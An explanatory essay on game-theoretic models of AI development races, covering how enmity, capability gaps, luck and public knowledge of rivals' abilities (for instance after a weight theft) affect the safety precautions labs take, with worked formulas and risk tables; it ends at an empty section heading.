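# Formal models of AI races: how public knowledge of rivals' capabilities affects safety

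## Races, safety and what rivals know

In game theory, an AI race is a contest in which several companies or states each try to be the first to build a very powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. Researchers have built small mathematical models of such races to work out how much care contestants will take and how likely a race is to end badly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote an early one, *Racing to the precipice* (2013), and several others have followed. A modeller can vary what the contestants know about each other, and the published models differ on whether it is safer for rivals to know how close they are.

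Suppose that a company has the strongest AI model in the world and thinks that its nearest rival, a foreign state's own project, is most of a year behind. It uses part of that lead to test each model for longer and to hold back releases that worry its staff. Then its security team discovers that the foreign state copied the model's weights months ago, and newspapers report the finding. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model.) The company lost its lead when the weights were copied, so the discovery and the news reports change only what people know. Whether they make the race more dangerous depends on how that knowledge affects people's choices, which is not obvious.

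### The parts of a race model

A race model has two or more teams, each a company or a state. A team's capability is how good it is at building the AI before it gains anything from cutting corners. In the simplest models, where all teams choose once and at the same time, the modeller draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling μ. A high μ means teams may differ a lot in skill, so skill counts for more than willingness to take risks. With two teams, the more capable one is the leader and the other is the laggard. The gap, written Δ, is the difference in capability between the leader and its nearest rival.

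Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). A lower s makes a team faster, and the team with the highest combined capability and speed wins the race. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. A disaster harms everyone, including the losing teams.

A team may give up safety even though a disaster would hit it too, partly because it keeps the whole of the extra chance of winning while the extra risk falls on everybody. Its choice also depends on what it thinks it would lose if another team won. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that its new system has dangerous capabilities. The company does not know whether its safeguards will hold, but it uses the system internally anyway because it fears that a less careful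 competitor would otherwise build something similar and overtake it.

That story is invented, but people close to policy reason similarly. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI czar, put the American lead over China at "only six to nine months" and concluded that every month counts, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Precautions also take time. Gupta writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that protecting weights properly would require cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of the supply chain and giving fewer employees access. These measures could slow the development of new models, so a hurried team is tempted to skip them even though they would prevent a theft.

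### Enmity and equilibrium

A team's enmity, written e, is how much it minds losing. When e = 0, the team considers a rival's safe victory as good as its own, and when e = 1, it considers that victory as bad as a disaster. Two companies in the same city might have low enmity towards each other, while two hostile states might have high enmity.

A small example with made-up numbers shows how enmity enters a team's choice. Two equally capable labs, A and B, can each take full care (s = 1) or hurry (s = 0.8). If they choose alike, each wins half the time; if only one hurries, it wins for certain. A safe victory is worth 10 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to both, and a rival's safe victory is worth 10 × (1 − e). With e = 1, the average payoffs are these, A's first:

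| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| A hurries | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

A gets more by hurrying whether B is careful (8 instead of 5) or hurries (4 instead of 0), and the same goes for B. So both hurry and get 4 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had been careful. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Such an outcome isn't necessarily good for anyone.

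The game can also have more than one equilibrium. If e drops below 0.4, a lab no longer minds losing enough to run a 20% risk of disaster when its rival is careful, so mutual care is an equilibrium. But for any e above 0, a lab facing a hurrying rival still does better to hurry, so mutual haste is also an equilibrium. Which one occurs depends on what each lab expects the other to do.

### What the teams know

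Teams' expectations depend on what they know, and modellers usually compare three information conditions. In all three, the teams know the rules of the race and the range μ.

- No information: a team knows neither its own capability nor anyone else's. This sounds odd, but capability here means how well a team will do at building something that nobody has built before, and a team may honestly not know whether its approach will work out.
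- Private information: each team knows its own capability but not the others'.
- Public information: every team knows every team's capability, and therefore the gap.

The models treat public information as common knowledge, which is a stronger assumption than everyone knowing it. Everyone must also know that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Both sides can know about a theft of model weights without it being common knowledge. At first only the thief knows. Then the owner finds traces of the intrusion and keeps quiet. Now both know, but the thief still thinks the owner is unaware and expects it to behave like a team with a comfortable lead. If a source inside the company tells the thief about the discovery, the thief knows that the owner knows, but the owner doesn't realize this. The theft becomes common knowledge only through something like a public, credible announcement that each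 side can see the other receive. Any of these steps may change what somebody does, even though the steps after the first reveal nothing about the weights that the thief didn't already know.

### What a thief gets

In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define a model's parameters as the numerical components, such as weights, that it learns from data in training and that determine how it processes inputs and produces outputs. They estimate that developing a leading closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That money pays for computing power, data and research, but a thief can copy the resulting parameters. Wasil and colleagues point out that running a stolen model may cost a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

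A thief can also train a stolen model further for its own purposes and remove the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues note that the thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give companies a reason to deploy their models safely.

Capability in a race model is the ability to build the AI that wins, and today's best weights are only part of what that takes. A rival that steals the weights does not get the owner's chips or data centres, the engineers who know why the model came out as it did, or the better model that the owner is already training. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, though the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier.

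If those numbers are right and a Chinese lab copied the best American model tomorrow, the two countries' best models would be equally capable. But the US would still have sixteen times as much computing power, and China's smaller supply would limit how many copies of the model it could run, how many experiments it could try and how fast it could train a successor. The gap would probably open again with the next American model, unless China copied that one too. It is hard to say how quickly, because Chinese labs have stayed within about half a year of the frontier with far fewer chips, so chips can't be the only factor. 80,000 Hours argues that the labs could not have stayed that close without American help.

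A stolen model would be more useful to the thief if it were good at AI research. Wasil and colleagues imagine a company whose systems make its research two to three times faster in one generation and ten times faster in the next. A rival that copied the weights of such systems would gain much of the company's research capacity as well as its product, limited by the chips it had to run them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite analysts who go further, arguing that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. That seems too strong for current models, but it becomes more plausible as models take over more of the research.

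### Has it happened?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways, for instance by getting into Microsoft's email systems. Press reports up to early December 2026 do not appear to confirm any theft of a frontier model's weights.

In September 2026 the US government accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and other Chinese firms of systematically stealing the capabilities of American models, according to The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026). The alleged method was to send the models millions of queries, not to copy their weights. In this technique, called distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". Chinese officials defend it as standard practice.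 The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 documents, reports that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller and cheaper system, but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The queries also pass through the model owner's servers, so the owner has some chance of noticing them.

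In the autumn of 2026, Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley, wrote to five American AI companies asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their model weights. He warned that a Chinese theft could wipe out the American lead with a single click. Alper, who reported on the letters for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, wrote that few cases of stolen weights are known. This wording is looser than "none confirmed", but it does not confirm a theft from a frontier developer.

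The later reports document how exposed the companies are. In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3 of a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Level 3 may keep out criminals but probably not a capable state. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic's own admission is better evidence. Gupta cites a risk report from August in which the company conceded that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level.

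The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A good intelligence service tries to leave no traces, and a company that found some would have commercial reasons to say little about them.

### The real gap and the believed gap

A leader can therefore be wrong about its own lead. Rendall and colleagues argue that governments can count rivals' planes and missiles, but AI capability is hard to count. They have to rely on assessments that are imprecise and often inaccurate, so rival states are likely to judge the balance of power differently. Secret cyberattacks add to the problem, since one side may enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already compromised its systems.

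The real gap is the difference in capability between the leader and the laggard. The believed gap is what a team thinks that difference is, and each team has its own belief. A theft changes the real gap, and teams change their beliefs when the theft is revealed.

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and everyone believes this. In March the laggard copies the leader's model weights, which cuts the real gap to three months. The laggard knows roughly how much the gap has shrunk, but the leader still believes it is eight months ahead and takes as much care as that lead seems to allow. When a newspaper reports the theft in September, the real gap stays the same, but the leader changes its estimate, not necessarily to three months. If the press and politicians take the theft to mean that the lead is gone, the leader may start to act as if the gap were zero. It might do the same if the report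 were false and nobody had stolen anything.

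## How the gap between rivals sets the leader's safety

In *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, republished in *AI & Society* in 2016), a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. A team with capability 1.5 that takes every precaution (safety level 1) scores 0.5, so it loses to a team with capability 1 that takes few precautions (safety level 0.2) and scores 0.8.

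Because safety is subtracted from capability, the two are measured on the same scale, and a team that drops all its precautions gains exactly 1 point. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret μ, the ceiling on capability, as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If μ = 0.5, even the weakest possible team can draw level with the strongest by giving up half its precautions. If μ = 3, many teams are more than 1 point behind the leader and can't beat a careful one even by dropping all their precautions.

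A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, the winner's safety level, so the winner's expected payoff is s and each loser's is (1 − e) × s. A loser's safety level has no effect on anyone's payoff.

### When everyone can see the gap

Public information is the easiest condition to solve. Suppose that e = 0.5, the leader is 0.2 ahead and both teams begin with full precautions. If neither changes its safety level, the leader wins and the laggard's expected payoff is 0.5. The laggard can raise that to almost 0.8 by lowering its safety to just under 0.8 and winning, so it does. The leader then lowers its own safety to just under 1 and regains the lead. The laggard cuts a little more, the leader responds, and the cuts continue.

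The process stops when the laggard no longer wants to overtake. If the leader's safety level is s, the laggard has to go below s − Δ to win. Winning then gives it just under s − Δ, and losing gives it (1 − e)s. It is indifferent between the two when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which means s = Δ/e.

In the example, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The laggard could still win by setting its own safety level just under 0.2, but its payoff would then be slightly less than 0.2, and losing gives it 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. So it stays behind, and the leader wins with a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

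At this point the two scores are level, so the model needs a rule for who wins ties. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a student draft that adds economic growth to this race model, states explicitly that the leader wins them. The leader can't take more care without losing the race, and taking less would add risk with no benefit. The laggard gains nothing by cutting safety further.

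If the gap is as large as e or larger, Δ/e comes to 1 or more, and the leader takes every precaution and still wins. So the leader's safety is Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller:

| Gap Δ | Leader's safety, e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This rule does not include the teams' absolute capability, so two closely matched teams take equally little care whether both are brilliant or both are mediocre.

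The model gives every team the same enmity, but the derivation only uses the laggard's. The leader cuts safety only as far as it must to keep the laggard from overtaking, and how far that is depends on how much the laggard minds losing. If the two enmities differed, the leader's own enmity would not affect how careful it was. To make a publicly close race safer, it would therefore be better to reassure the laggard than the leader.

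When e is below 1, any safety level for the leader between Δ and Δ/e can be an equilibrium. This is because a laggard that expects to lose gives up nothing by taking even fewer precautions, and if it does, the leader has to lower its safety too. In the lower equilibria, though, the laggard risks winning with so little safety that it would rather have lost, so it has no good reason to play that way. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race and finds a single equilibrium. As the luck shrinks to nothing, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e and the laggard's approaches (1 − e)Δ/e. This also supports choosing Δ/e, although Δ/e is the most careful of the possible outcomes.

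Lower enmity (e) has the same effect as a wider gap, so anything that makes losing less painful increases safety. *Racing to the precipice* suggests building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects. Bova and colleagues model an advance agreement between firms that the winner will donate part of its profits to good causes. Suppose that e = 0.8 and the winner pledges half the prize to causes that the firms like fairly well (they regard such a donation as 20% as bad as a disaster). In their formula, the pledge multiplies e by 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.2), lowering it to about 0.44. With a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety rises from 0.375 to 0.675. They also find that firms would seldom want to back out of the pledge after learning each other's capabilities, if they trust the winner to pay.

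### When teams know less

With no information, all teams are in the same position, so in equilibrium they all choose the same safety level s. Each of the n teams then wins with probability 1/n. To find s, we consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The wider the range of capabilities, the less likely it is that the best rival sits just ahead of the team, where a small gain in score is enough to pass it.
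- Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, es. The gain is therefore ε × es/μ.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the team now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. This costs it ε/n.

The gain and the loss are equal when es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, each takes half of the possible precautions.

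In the private case, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses its safety level based on it. A more capable team takes more care, but not so much that it loses its advantage, so the most capable team still wins. A team with capability x therefore wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Now let this team lower its safety by ε. It overtakes rivals that are slightly more capable than it is, and how many depends on how tightly the scores are packed. If safety rises with capability at a rate s′, scores rise only at the rate 1 − s′, so a gain of ε in score covers ε/(1 − s′) in capability. The best rival falls within this band with probability (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/μⁿ⁻¹ times its width. Each such case is worth es to the team, as before. On the other side, the extra risk ε hurts in all the cases where the team was winning anyway, and these have probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.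 If we set gain equal to loss and cancel what the two sides share, we get

es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′).

The solution is a straight line through zero, s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. For two teams, this simplifies to s = x/(1 + e). If e = 1, a team with capability 0.4 then chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a team with capability 1.6 chooses 0.8.

μ drops out because a team's safety matters only if the team wins, and it wins only when its rivals are no more capable than it is. Given that, the rivals' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and the team's own capability x, whatever the value of μ. The same reasoning explains why weak teams are reckless. A weak team has a chance only if its rivals are weak too, in which case they are probably close behind it or just ahead.

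### The average risk of disaster

These rules give the winner's safety for particular capabilities. To compare the three conditions as a whole, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman average the risk over all the capabilities that the teams might have drawn. For low μ the averages are simple. Two random draws between 0 and μ are μ/3 apart on average, so under public information the average safety is μ/(3e) as long as μ is no larger than e. The better of two draws averages 2μ/3, so under private information the average safety is 2μ/(3(1 + e)) as long as μ is no larger than 1 + e. Beyond those points, some winners reach full safety and the average has to allow for the maximum. The formulas in *Racing to the precipice* give these risks for two teams:

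| Enmity e | Range μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Ignorance is safest in every row and for all values of e and μ, except for ties when the risk is zero or μ is zero. A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has to choose for the average case, so it can't react to being weak or to having a rival close behind.

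At low μ and e = 1, private and public information are equally unsafe. When enmity e falls to 0.5, the leader's safety under public information doubles, because the divisor of Δ falls from 1 to 0.5. Under private information the divisor falls from 2 to 1.5, so safety rises by only a third. Lower enmity therefore helps much more when everyone can see the gap, and makes public information safer than private.

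At high μ the order reverses. In the last row, e = 0.5 and μ = 3. Under private information, a team takes full care if its capability is at least 1.5, so there is a risk only when both teams fall below 1.5, which happens in 25% of races. Under public information, there is a risk whenever the gap is below 0.5, however capable the teams are, which happens in 31% of races. If μ doubles to 6, both teams fall below 1.5 in only 6% of races, but the gap is still below 0.5 in 16%.

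In general, private information is dangerous only if every team is weak, while public information is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close. As μ grows, skill differs more between teams and both situations become less likely. The probability that all n teams are weak falls as 1/μⁿ, but the probability of a close finish falls only as 1/μ, so close finishes remain fairly common.

### Where public information becomes the riskier kind

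Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman show the reversal in graphs and don't give the point where it happens, but for two teams it follows from their formulas. When μ is at least e + 1, the average risk is (1 + e)²/(3μ²) under private information and simplifies to e/μ − e²/(3μ²) under public information. If we multiply both by 3μ², public information is riskier when 3eμ − e² is larger than (1 + e)², which means

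μ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e).

When μ is between e and e + 1, only the public case has winners who reach full safety, and the condition becomes

1 − e/μ > ((1 − e)/(1 + e))^(1/3).

When μ is below e, public information is never the riskier of the two. The turning point falls in the middle range if e is above about 0.62 and in the upper range otherwise. Some values calculated from these conditions:

| Enmity e | Public information is riskier when μ exceeds |
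|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.25 | 2.17 |
| 0.1 | 4.07 |

So for bitter rivals, public information is worse over almost the whole range where skill matters. For friendly rivals, it is worse only when μ is high, and the risk is already low there. At e = 0.1, the turning point is μ = 4.07, where the risk is about 2.4% with or without public information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues print the first of these conditions with a cube, (e + 1)³, where the algebra gives a square. The cube is probably a mistake, and it changes the result. For e = 1, it would put the turning point at μ = 3 and so make public information safer at μ = 2, but the risk there is 42% with public information and 33% without it.

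The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* overstates these results by saying that danger grows the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. This is true when teams move from no information to either private or public information, but not always when they move from private to public, as the third row of the risk table shows and the body of the paper acknowledges. The EA Forum's wiki entry *AI race* claims only that risk rises in the first case.

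The step from private to public knowledge is also the one that somebody could act on, because a lab can decide whether to share what it has learned about its own abilities but can't easily forget it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity and μ are low, and to keep it secret when they are higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and therefore to reach agreements. The EA Forum entry adds that if people come to believe ignorance is safer, teams may adopt a culture of secrecy, which could do harm of its own. In terms of the model, secrecy might raise e while hiding Δ, so a net benefit is far from certain.

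### One known gap against the average over all gaps

The averages over all possible gaps show whether, before anyone has measured the gap, it would be better for the teams to be able to see it. They don't show what happens when the teams learn that they are, say, 0.1 apart. The rule Δ/e is enough to work that out. As the gap shrinks to zero, the leader's safety also falls to zero, for any μ and any enmity above 0. With lower enmity, the gap has to be smaller before safety gets low.

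Two races with e = 1 and μ = 2 show how much a leader's safety level can depend on whether it knows its rival's capability or only its own. In the first race, the capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7. Under private information, the leader knows that it is strong, so it chooses a safety level of 0.9 and runs a 10% risk. Under public information, it sees that it leads by only 0.1 and runs a 90% risk. In the second race, the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2. The leader runs a 40% risk under private information, but under public information it sees that it is a full point ahead, takes every precaution and runs no risk.

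There is a simple dividing line between the two kinds of race. With two teams, public information makes the race safer if Δ/e is larger than x/(1 + e), where x is the leader's capability. This is the same as saying that the laggard's capability is less than 1/(1 + e) of the leader's. For e = 1 the laggard has to be less than half as capable, and for e = 0.5 less than two-thirds. (If the leader is so capable that it would take full care anyway, public information can't improve on that.)

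When μ is at most 1 + e, public information makes a race between a random pair of teams safer with probability 1/(1 + e), so for e = 1 it helps in half of all races and hurts in the other half. At μ = 2, public information still lowers average safety, because the harm in close races outweighs the benefit in lopsided ones.

Publishing capabilities can therefore make races safer on average even if a particular announcement would be very dangerous. When a stolen model erases a lead and the news gets out, the teams learn that the gap between them is small. The averages in the table are then a poor guide, even for values of e and μ at which they favour openness.

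### More than two teams

The number of teams affects safety differently in the three conditions. With no information, s = μ/(en), so every extra team lowers everyone's safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making a victory riskier, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

With public information, an extra team doesn't change the leader's safety unless it takes second place. The leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, because a third team, being further behind, would have to cut safety even more to win. But with more teams, the runner-up is likely to be closer. The average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

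With private information there are two effects, and they pull in opposite directions. Every team takes less care, because the divisor in x/(en − e + 1) grows with n. But the winner is the best of more draws, so it is likely to be a strong team, and strong teams take more care. Which effect is larger depends on μ. These are the average risks for e = 0.5, again calculated from the paper's formulas:

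| Range μ | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 6 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| 6 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

At μ = 2, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk in every condition. At μ = 6, the same increase cuts the risk to a quarter under private information but more than doubles it under public information. So when there are many teams and their skill varies widely, the risk depends heavily on whether the teams know each other's capabilities. For e = 0.5, five teams with private information are safer than two once μ is above about 3.8.

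*Racing to the precipice* concludes that groups should merge. Splitting a team up would help only in special cases, and the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities. But in the model, fewer teams just means fewer random draws from the same range, whereas a real merger would probably produce a team stronger than either of its parts. A merger between the leader and the runner-up would widen the gap to the next team and make the race safer. If the second and third teams merged instead, they might come close to the leader, and by the rule Δ/e, the race would become more dangerous if the merger were publicly known.

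### How much rests on the assumptions

The most important assumption is probably that the highest score always wins. When scores are nearly level, a laggard can therefore turn certain defeat into certain victory with an arbitrarily small cut in safety. This drives two equal teams to cut safety to zero. Emery-Xu and colleagues object that states don't understand the research process well enough to have such certainty. They include luck in their model, which weakens the temptation to undercut a rival on safety.

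Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (*Information in risky technology races*) also note, in a summary for a general audience, that the top AI labs regularly publish results on their capabilities and still invest a good deal in safety research, which doesn't seem to fit the original model. This is weak evidence against the model, because labs would also behave this way under the rule Δ/e if their rivals had low enmity or if they were comfortably ahead. Nobody has measured enmity or the size of the lead.

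A second assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman defend it in a footnote, arguing that if a careless team gets a disastrous AI first, that team has won the race. This is true by definition, but it leaves out accidents during testing and the possibility that a team comes second and builds its own AI anyway. That possibility seems quite likely if the second team already has a copy of someone else's model.

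Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count for up to half of the total. With two teams, no information, no luck, e = 1 and μ = 2, both teams take every precaution in the original model, and the risk is 0%. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, each team takes only half of them and the risk rises to 50%. Each team benefits less from its own precautions because they partly protect a world in which its rival has won, which it doesn't value at all when e = 1. At least in this case, the original assumption that only the winner's precautions count may make the race look safer than it is.

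The teams also choose their safety levels only once, which is why *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) classes the model as a static game. The story about teams trimming their precautions step by step illustrates how they might reach the equilibrium, but the model has no such steps. Real teams that watched each other cut precautions would have time to see where this was leading, and might stop.

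A lab can also change its mind about safety for reasons unrelated to its rivals. If its leaders come to believe that the system they are building could kill people, they may well spend far more on precautions than they had planned. This mostly weakens the finding that teams are better off not knowing their own capability. In the model, a team that learns its capability learns only how likely it is to win, whereas a real lab also learns how dangerous its work has become. The finding about a small public gap is affected less, since it doesn't depend on whether teams would be safer without knowing their own capability. But it would also weaken if fear of the technology grew as the teams neared the end of the race.

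The model counts speed as the only effect of skimping on safety, but a company with a record of accidents and leaks also loses customers and staff, and it may attract regulators. A firm will therefore take ordinary precautions anyway, because they benefit it, and the model can be read as covering only the further precautions that would put the firm at a net disadvantage. It is less clear how many precautions against a catastrophe belong in the first group, and a state project that works in secret has fewer customers to lose.

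In the original model, very small gaps produce risks close to 100% because a team can pick any safety level down to zero, where a disaster is certain. In their preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that governments have fewer options. In their model, a state either pauses (s = 1) or races with a 15% chance of catastrophe (s = 0.85). If we put that choice into the original race, where the best score always wins, the risk can never exceed 15%, and it falls to zero when the leader is more than 0.15 ahead. A small gap is still worse than a large one, but how much worse depends on how low a safety level teams can choose.

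Finally, enmity can't exceed 1 in the model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman mention teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but don't analyze them. With two teams and public information, the laggard has already dropped all its precautions at e = 1, and the leader's safety equals the gap. A laggard with greater enmity has no precautions left to drop, so the leader can keep the same level of safety. However, the model doesn't include sabotage or war, and such a team would presumably look for other ways to stop the leader.

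Roussel and colleagues want to allow for a catastrophe whose harm far exceeds the benefit of winning, and they present this as a departure from the older model. For the payoffs, it is mostly a change of units. They give a safe winner 1, a safe loser 1 − W and everyone −C after a catastrophe, where W is the winner's advantage and C is the harm from losing control. If we rescale these payoffs so that a catastrophe is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1, the safe loser gets 1 − W/(1 + C), so the older model's enmity e equals W/(1 + C).

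With W = 1 and C = 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a win is good, and e is 0.25. A public gap of 0.2 then supports a safety level of 0.8. If C were 0, the same gap would support only 0.2. So the leader becomes safer if the laggard grows more afraid of a catastrophe, even if the laggard doesn't like the leader any better.

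## How luck in the race changes the effect of public knowledge

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in a paper published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* (online in 2023, in print in 2024), keep that model's payoffs and scores but give the lower-scoring team some chance of winning. They argue that research depends partly on luck, so a weaker team may find the right combination of ideas first. The change matters for a theft that becomes public, because the original model predicts near-certain disaster when two rivals know that they are level.

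### Decisiveness

If a team's score is d higher than its rival's, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m × d)),

where exp(z) means 2.718 to the power z. The number m is the decisiveness of the race, which is how surely a small advantage in score wins it. At m = 0 every race is a coin toss. A team that is 0.2 ahead wins 60% of the time at m = 2 and 98% of the time at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the formula turns into the original rule that the highest score always wins.

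Decisiveness also measures how much a team gains by cutting corners. If two teams are equally capable, but one takes every precaution and the other takes none, the reckless team wins 88% of the time at m = 2 and more than 99% at m = 5. So even at m = 5, luck matters only when the scores are fairly close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. An earlier draft of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), suggests that an AI race would be highly decisive if known algorithms only needed more computing power, and less so if nobody knew which algorithms would work.

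### When both teams can see the gap

To find the equilibrium under public information, suppose that a team wins with probability p and lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε × m × p(1 − p). Each extra win is worth its own safety level minus (1 − e) times its rival's, because that is the difference between winning and losing. Against this, the team runs an extra risk ε in the share p of races that it was winning anyway. Gain and loss are equal when

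own safety − (1 − e) × rival's safety = 1/(m(1 − p)).

The same condition holds for the rival, unless either team has already reached full safety. When the teams know they are tied, p is one half and both choose the same safety level, so the condition becomes s = 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. With m = 5, two bitter rivals (e = 1) each take 40% of the possible precautions, and two milder rivals (e = 0.5) each take 80%. In the original model, both pairs would take none.

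When the teams are unequal and e = 1, the leader's safety is 1/(m(1 − p)) and the laggard's is 1/(mp), where p is now the leader's chance of winning. Putting these into the formula for the chance of winning gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − 1/p = mΔ.

The paper gives no worked examples, but they can be calculated from these conditions. If m = 5 and the gap is 0.55, the leader wins 70% of the time with a safety level of 0.67, and the laggard wins the other 30% with a safety level of 0.29. The total risk is 0.7 × 0.33 + 0.3 × 0.71, or about 45%, and almost half of it comes from the laggard.

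If the laggard now steals the leader's model and both know that they are level, each takes 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%. In the original model, the same change raises the risk from 45% to 100%. The effect of closing the gap depends heavily on m, as these calculations for e = 1 show:

| Decisiveness m | Risk at a known gap of 0.55 | Risk at a known tie |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 24% | 33% |
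| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 55% | 80% |
| 20 | 55% | 90% |
| No luck | 45% | 100% |

At m = 2, closing the gap makes the race safer. Cutting corners gains a team so little that two evenly matched rivals both take every precaution. With a gap of 0.55, the leader still takes every precaution, but the laggard's level of precaution drops to 0.77, and the laggard wins about a third of the time.

A team cuts safety more when it is behind because extra risk hurts it only if it wins, and it doesn't expect to win often. In the example with m = 5, the theft raises the laggard's level of care from 0.29 to 0.4 and lowers the leader's from 0.67 to 0.4. The risk rises because the leader's level changes more and the leader was more likely to win.

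Luck therefore makes close races safer, but it makes lopsided races more dangerous because a careless team that is behind sometimes wins. At m = 5 and e = 1, the two effects cancel at a gap of about 0.55, which is why the risk in the example is the same with and without luck. When the leader is 1.03 ahead, the original model gives no risk, but the model with luck gives 15%.

In a model where states can only race or pause, Roussel and colleagues similarly find that a less certain outcome makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions. But in one region, which they call Subversion, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

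### The published comparison of private and public information

Emery-Xu and colleagues report three main results:

- Risk mostly rises with m. They prove this for no information and private information (except where the risk is zero). For public information, they prove only that risk is higher in a race without luck than in one decided by luck alone. In their simulations it rises steeply and then falls slightly once m passes 20.
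- Having no information is never riskier than having private information.
- Public information is safer than private information unless m is high.

The last result would mean that the original model's warning against public knowledge applies only to races with little luck. In the paper's main figure, where μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer up to about m = 6 and riskier above that.

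Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the change by two opposing effects. Teams compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners to get ahead if they learn that they are close. Luck weakens the second effect because a small cut in safety no longer decides the race, so level rivals quickly become more careful as m falls. Teams with private information never learn whether they are close or far apart. The researchers argue that these teams respond less to a fall in m, so at some point the race with public knowledge becomes safer.

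The first effect does not always apply to the laggard. When e = 1, only the leader takes more care on discovering a wide gap. The laggard takes less care than it would at a tie, as in the examples above. A laggard with lower enmity may take more care instead. At e = 0.5 and m = 10, it takes 0.4 of the precautions at a known tie but about 0.6 when it is hopelessly behind and the leader is fully careful. Telling a laggard that it can't win therefore makes it safer only if enmity is low enough for the given m.

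### A problem with the private-information formula

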